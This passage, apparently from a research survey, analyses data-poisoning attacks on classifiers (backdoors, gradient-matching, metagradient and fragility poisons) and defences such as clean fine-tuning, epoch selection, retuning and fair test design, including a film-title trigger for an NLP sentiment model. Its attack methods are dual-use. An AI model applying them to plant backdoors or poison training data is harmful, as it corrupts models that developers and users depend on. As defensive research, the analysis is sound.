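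The learning rate had a large effect even with the full clean dataset. In ordinary fine-tuning, a constant rate of 0.0001 left the backdoor working after 100 epochs, 0.001 weakened it gradually, and 0.1 removed it within one epoch but reduced accuracy. A higher rate also strengthens the effect of any poison still in the data, so these results apply only once the developer has clean data. They may also explain part of the disagreement between studies. In their availability test, Pawelczyk and colleagues searched learning rates only up to 0.00005, 2,000 times lower than Sha and colleagues' usual peak. If Pawelczyk and colleagues used similar rates in their targeted tests, those tests do not show that clean training at much higher rates would fail.

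The data must also be free of poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cites earlier work that found that even retraining from scratch brings the backdoor back if some unidentified poison stays in the dataset. Removing most of the poison may not be enough, because a backdoor may need only a few poisoned examples.

The most direct way to increase the overlap is to add correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. In the two-weight model, if 1% of the training images are like this, b shrinks as fast as it does when clean images resemble the trigger with a typical strength of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the attack would fail after about 690 steps, even if no other image contained any of the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to approximate such images. Zhu and colleagues alter clean images until the backdoored model gives them the attacker's label, while trying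 to preserve their original content, then train the model on these images with their true labels. They report that attack success stayed low even after attempts to reactivate the backdoor.

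## Whether the defender can see the damage and the attacker can plan for the defence

A developer who tries three optimisers with three schedules each, and saves a model after each of 100 epochs, has 900 models to choose from. Developers usually choose by accuracy on held-out validation images, as in the early stopping that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues studied. This works well only if validation accuracy ranks the models in roughly the same order as accuracy on clean test images would.

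### When the validation images are poisoned too

If a developer holds back a tenth of a dataset for validation, the validation images come from the same source as the training images. If an attacker has altered every image in the dataset, the validation images carry the same perturbations.

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained networks on five poisons of this kind. Accuracy was at least 99.98% on validation images with the perturbation, but only 10% to 15% on clean ones. A developer who saw only the first figure would think training had gone almost perfectly.

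Those figures are for fully trained networks, so they do not show how validation accuracy changes from epoch to epoch. The poison with 1,024 colour regions, described earlier, can illustrate the effect on early stopping. Clean accuracy was 66.58% at the best epoch and 11.64% at the last. Suppose that accuracy on perturbed images was 90% at the best epoch and 100% at the last. If a share v of the validation images are perturbed, the validation score is

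v · (accuracy on perturbed images) + (1 − v) · (accuracy on clean images)

| Perturbed share of validation set | Score at best epoch | Score at last epoch | Epoch the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.6% | 11.6% | Best |
| 50% | 78.3% | 55.8% | Best |
| 90% | 87.7% | 91.2% | Last |
| 100% | 90.0% | 100.0% | Last |

When every validation image is perturbed, the validation score rises by 10 points between the two epochs while clean accuracy falls by 55, so the developer keeps the worse model. In this example, the developer would need only about 15% of the validation images to be clean to rank the two epochs correctly.

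A developer can test for this kind of poison without any clean images. Zhu and colleagues train a very simple network on the dataset and treat the data as poisoned if the network's training accuracy exceeds about 70%. A linear classifier can fit only 46.53% of the clean CIFAR-10 training set. When they added a random pattern for each class, a linear classifier built from those patterns correctly labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images. Random cropping and flipping can hide the patterns from a linear classifier, in which case they use a two-layer network. A three-layer network is unsuitable because it also fits clean data well.

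Developers can use the test to tell when not to trust validation accuracy, but not to choose which epoch to keep. The test is also unlikely to detect poison in a small part of the dataset. If an attacker altered 2.5% of the images, fitting every altered image could raise the simple network's accuracy by only a few points.

### When the validation labels are noisy

Random label noise does much less harm to a validation set. Suppose that a share q of the validation labels has moved to wrong classes chosen uniformly from K classes, and that a model's true accuracy is A. The model agrees with the validation label when both are right, or when both are wrong in the same way, so its measured accuracy is

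(1 − q)A + q(1 − A)/(K − 1)

Each extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − qK/(K − 1) points to this score. The ranking is therefore correct on average as long as q is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. With 20% noise, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score about 64% and 72%.

More noise makes the gaps harder to detect. With 80% noise, a true difference of five points shrinks to 0.56 points, about the same as the standard error of one model's score on 5,000 images. The developer would need many more validation images to tell the two models apart.

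The formula also requires the errors to be spread evenly, because consistent errors can reverse a ranking even when most labels are correct. Suppose 40% of cat photographs in the validation set have the label "dog". One model labels 70% of cats correctly and calls the rest dogs, while another labels 75% correctly and calls the rest birds. The first scores 54% on these photographs (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and the second 45% (0.75 × 0.6), so the developer would choose the less accurate model.

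### What clean validation images do not show

Backdoors and targeted attacks can leave clean accuracy unchanged, so two epochs with the same validation score can have very different attack success rates.

In one test, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* used the title of a James Bond film as the trigger for an attack on a model that judged whether a text was positive or negative. Ordinary validation accuracy rose much faster than the effect of the poison, then largely levelled off. The usual rule is to stop at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, which may come late on this plateau. If accuracy were 94.0% at epoch 3 and 94.1% at epoch 10, the model would train on the poison for seven more epochs to gain 0.1 points.

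A developer could instead keep the earliest epoch whose score is within, say, half a point of the best. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but it helps only if the model learns the backdoor after the clean task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov plant a stand-in backdoor in their own training data, which gives a more direct signal because the developer knows its trigger and can measure its success.

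Backdoors sometimes lower clean accuracy. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compared five backdoors in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was between 83% and 87%, against 89% without poison. A developer who had not trained the same model on clean data might not recognise 87% as low. The size of the drop was also a poor guide to how often a backdoor worked. One backdoor left accuracy at 84% and worked 58% of the time, while another left it at 85% and worked 90% of the time.

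### Poison that makes a model fragile

The main attack in that paper has no trigger or target. It is meant to produce a model that performs normally in training and validation but makes mistakes after deployment, when images contain a little noise or someone alters them slightly to fool it.

The attack works on curvature with respect to the pixels of an image, whereas the Hessian in earlier sections described curvature with respect to the model's parameters. If the loss is low at an image but curves steeply around it, the model classifies that image correctly and still fails when the pixels change slightly. The attacker alternates between two steps:

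1. Train a model on the original and altered images together, so that it fits both.
2. Adjust the alterations to keep the loss on the altered images low while increasing its curvature around them.

He and colleagues measure curvature by the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian. Computing this matrix took about eight seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so they instead compute its product with a single vector, which takes about 0.008 seconds. The attacker needs the full training set but does not need to know the victim's architecture, since alterations computed with a VGG16 also worked on other networks.

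The table gives accuracy on clean images and, for CIFAR-10, on images with added Gaussian noise.

| Network and data | Clean images: normal model | Clean images: poisoned model | Noisy images: normal model | Noisy images: poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 72% | 72% | – | – |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 41% |
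| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |

The claim that poisoned models look normal holds on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell by at most one point on the three networks tested. Even so, the smallest change that fooled the ResNet-18, relative to the size of the image, fell from 0.28% to 0.09%. On CIFAR-10, the poison lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 14 points, which a developer would notice if they had a matched clean run to compare. The ResNet-18 trained on clean data was also much less accurate than the 94.56% that Fowl and colleagues report for the same architecture, so the poison might have a different effect under a better training recipe.

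He and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware training. It raised the poisoned ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 79% but left it almost as fragile as before, probably because the method looks for parameters around which the loss is flat, while the attack makes the loss steep around the images. Training that directly penalised curvature around the images made the network more robust than the normal one, but reduced its accuracy to 71%.

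Choosing the epoch with the best clean accuracy would not protect against this attack. A developer could add noise to the validation images and compare the results with a clean model's, but would first have to suspect that the model was fragile.

### Poison that survives training from scratch

An attacker who cannot see the victim's training run has to prepare poison that works for starting parameters and batches they do not know. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) does this by matching gradients. Suppose the attacker wants a network to label one photograph of an otter as a dog. Adding that photograph to the training set with the label "dog" would work, but a person checking the data could spot it. The attacker instead makes small changes to real dog photographs so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter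 would.

Let a be the gradient from the otter photograph with the label "dog", and b the average gradient from the altered dog photographs. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, holds its parameters fixed, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. The gradients cover every layer of the network, whereas feature collision depends on an internal representation that changes when the victim trains from scratch.

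Now let g be the gradient of a training step and φ the angle between g and a. If M is an upper limit on how steeply the otter's loss can curve, a step of gradient descent is certain to make the label "dog" more likely for the otter when

η < 2 cos φ · ‖a‖ / (M‖g‖)

where η is the learning rate. A lower learning rate makes this condition easier to satisfy, so cutting the rate during training would not necessarily weaken the attack. Geiping and colleagues prove a related result, in which training approaches a stationary point of the attacker's loss if the steps are small enough and the gradients stay aligned. Alignment is a strong assumption, because the attacker matches the gradients at only one set of parameters. In a test with a ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout poisoned training, while in clean training it turned negative after an early phase.

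The attacker can also plan for the victim's defences. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the attack always succeeded when the victim did not randomly crop or flip the training images. Success fell to 32.5% when the victim did, but rose to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while preparing the poison. These rates come from only ten targets, with eight victim networks for each, but the differences are large. An attacker who expects data augmentation may therefore be able to remove much of the protection that augmentation gave in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests.

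An attacker can prepare for an unknown architecture in the same way. The success rate against VGG11 rose from 8% to 35% when the poison was made with six networks, including two VGG11s, instead of one ResNet-18.

The attack worked in these experiments even though the victim models were trained using standard SGD with momentum, weight decay and learning rate cuts. Geiping and colleagues reduced its success rate to below 15% with differentially private training, but validation accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points.

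### Poison computed through the whole training run

A metagradient measures how a small change to the training data would affect the finished model's loss. It takes the whole training run into account, while gradient matching uses one snapshot of a network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) use metagradients for an availability attack in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They train a network, calculate how each pixel of the poisoned images affected its validation loss, change the pixels to increase that loss, and repeat.

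The calculation works backwards through every training step, which would normally require storing the network's state at each one. The algorithm stores only some of the states and reruns short parts of training to recover the rest. For a run of 4,096 steps, it could store about 24 states at a time and would perform roughly seven times as many training steps as an ordinary run.

Metagradients for standard training were often infinite or otherwise useless, because tiny changes to the data had erratic effects on the result. Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the network to make its response smoother, for example by dividing its final output by ten. They then let the attacker replace 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) with images that had valid pixel values.

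| Training recipe and attack | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed recipe, metagradient poison | 92.4% | 78% |
| Standard recipe, same metagradient poison | 92.8% | 82.6% |

Under the same limits, gradient cancelling, which starts from a chosen bad model, reduced accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues reported much larger losses, including 13.7 points on a ResNet-18, but Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to pixel values outside the valid range. The earlier results therefore overstate what gradient cancelling can do with real images, but the metagradient results show that a stronger attack can do serious damage with valid pixel values.

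About 70% of the damage carried over to the standard recipe, even though the attacker had computed the poison for the smoothed one. The poison also worked on networks with new starting parameters and a new order of images. But the differences Engstrom and colleagues describe between the two recipes are in the network's design, so the comparison does not show whether the damage would persist with a different optimiser or after hundreds of epochs instead of 12.

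### When the developer retunes

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that experiments on earlier attacks may exaggerate the harm, because they compute the poison for fixed settings and then train the victim with those same settings. A developer who tunes the settings after the data is poisoned may choose different ones, which may make the poison less effective.

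They tested it with the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Such a penalty adds curvature in every direction so, by the displacement formula, poison moves the parameters much less along the flattest directions. Adding 0.1 to a curvature of 0.01 reduces the displacement elevenfold. But the penalty also pulls the parameters away from values that suit the clean data.

The developer chose the strength of the penalty that minimised the error on 500 or 1,000 trusted images, for a training set of 5,000. The attacker knew the tuning method and the trusted images, and could inject up to 1,750 poisoned examples, or 35% of the training set size. The attacker computed these examples to maximise the error on the trusted images.

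With no penalty, the attack greatly increased the test error of logistic regression and small neural networks. For logistic regression, a penalty tuned on clean data and then kept fixed reduced the damage only slightly. A very strong fixed penalty limited the damage but made the models less accurate when there was no attack. When the developer retuned the penalty, the error rose only moderately under attack, and accuracy without an attack remained good. The chosen penalty became stronger as the amount of poison increased, and then levelled off.

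This result requires the trusted images. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data into training and validation parts, would leave poison in both. However, a larger trusted set was not always better, partly because the attacker in these tests could also use it to design more effective poison.

The work of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues supports retuning in general, but not yet for the settings at issue here. They tuned only the penalty, on two-class tasks such as telling aeroplanes from frogs, and their largest network had fewer than 200,000 parameters. They also studied only availability attacks. A developer tuning for accuracy on trusted images would have had little reason to choose settings that weakened a backdoor.

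### What a fair test needs

A fair test would let the developer choose the epoch, optimiser and schedule after the data is poisoned, using a trusted validation set of a stated size. The developer should run the same search for the matched clean model, because better settings may improve clean models too. The final scores should come from separate test images. With 500 validation images, a 90% accurate model's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the best of 900 candidates will probably have a validation score above its true accuracy.

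Tests should use two sets of poison, one prepared for the developer's original settings and one for the full range of settings the developer searches. If retuning works only against the first, the defence depends on the attacker not expecting it. An attacker who recomputes the poison at every step, as in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, needs a separate test, because changing the settings would then also change the training data.

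Researchers know the trigger or target in backdoor and targeted attacks, so they can also measure the attack success rate, but they should not use it to choose the model. Detecting the damage from deferred poisoning requires testing the model on slightly altered images.

The experiment would test nine combinations of optimiser and schedule on two sets of poison and a clean comparison. With five runs of each, it would take 135 training runs, far fewer than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's search for resistant settings. Preparing the second set of poison would probably take more computation than the training runs, because the attacker would have to account for all nine combinations.
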